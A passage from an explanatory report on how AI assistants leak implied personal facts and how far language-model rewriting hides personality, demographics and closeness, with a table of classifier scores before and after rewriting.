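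The researchers counted a reply as stating a fact only if it contained the name of the condition or a close equivalent. Under this narrow definition, asking for insulin storage or a halal meal only implies the fact, although most readers would find it as clear as a statement. Other clues were subtler, such as asking for a low-sodium meal or needing to be back before sundown on Friday.

Removing the name of the condition from the assistant's memory didn't solve the problem. In one version of the test, Huang and colleagues deleted words such as "type 1 diabetes" but left the rest of each entry, including mentions of insulin and glucose monitors. With the privacy-aware prompt, the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 25.3%, compared with 25.2% before the deletion. The researchers suggest that an assistant could ask whether a room has a refrigerator without saying why, and check with the user before sending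 anything revealing.

### Personality and closeness after rewriting

All these tests concern facts such as health, location or occupation. Wang and colleagues used the same eight facts as a prompt in *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025). They include relationship status, but not personality or how close two people are.

Clues to personality are probably harder to remove from a text than clues to location, because evidence of extraversion can be spread across hundreds of small choices of subject, wording and tone, while a location may depend on one landmark. Suppose 40 features of someone's writing each have a correlation of 0.05 with extraversion, and their errors are unrelated. An estimate that combines them would have a correlation of 0.30 with extraversion. Removing ten of the features would lower that only to 0.26, and removing half would lower it to 0.22.

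The best evidence comes from research on using language models to polish text rather than to protect privacy. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used 2,348 essays by people who had also taken the 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite the essays using neutral prompts, such as a request to rephrase the text. Programs trained on the original essays then predicted whether each writer was high or low on each trait. The researchers did the same for other characteristics, using texts such as speeches in the US Congress.

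The table shows the programs' F1 scores. The last column is the share of their advantage over random guessing that survived the rewriting.

| Characteristic | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 61% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 53% |
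| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 48% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15% |

Rewriting therefore reduced the programs' ability to infer personality by about two-fifths. The reduction wasn't larger partly because the content stayed almost the same. In an example from *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), a student admits to spending most of the weekend partying when they should have been studying. The rephrased version is more formal but still mentions the partying, which is some evidence of low conscientiousness. Some clues in word choice also survived. In the later study, long words were no longer significantly related to openness after rewriting, but swearing and the use of "I" still were.

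Rewriting also biased the remaining estimates, so the programs tended to judge writers as less extraverted, more open and more agreeable than they were. Someone who polishes a job application with a language model might therefore get a misleading personality profile rather than no profile.

A tool designed for privacy might hide more. It could apply the guess-and-rewrite method to personality traits, and remove revealing topics as well as revealing words. *LEX-EC* (2026), which masks parts of a text to find which words a model uses to classify personality, could help identify what to change. However, the programs in the polishing study were trained only on original essays. A company that trained its software on rewritten text, or used a much stronger model, might recover more of the writers' personalities.

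None of these tests measured whether rewriting text hides closeness. Rewriting could remove the intimate words that helped predict closeness in the early Facebook studies, but it wouldn't change who writes to whom, how often or at what time. The models that ranked students' contacts from phone records used only that kind of information, so a messaging company could still estimate closeness without reading the messages.
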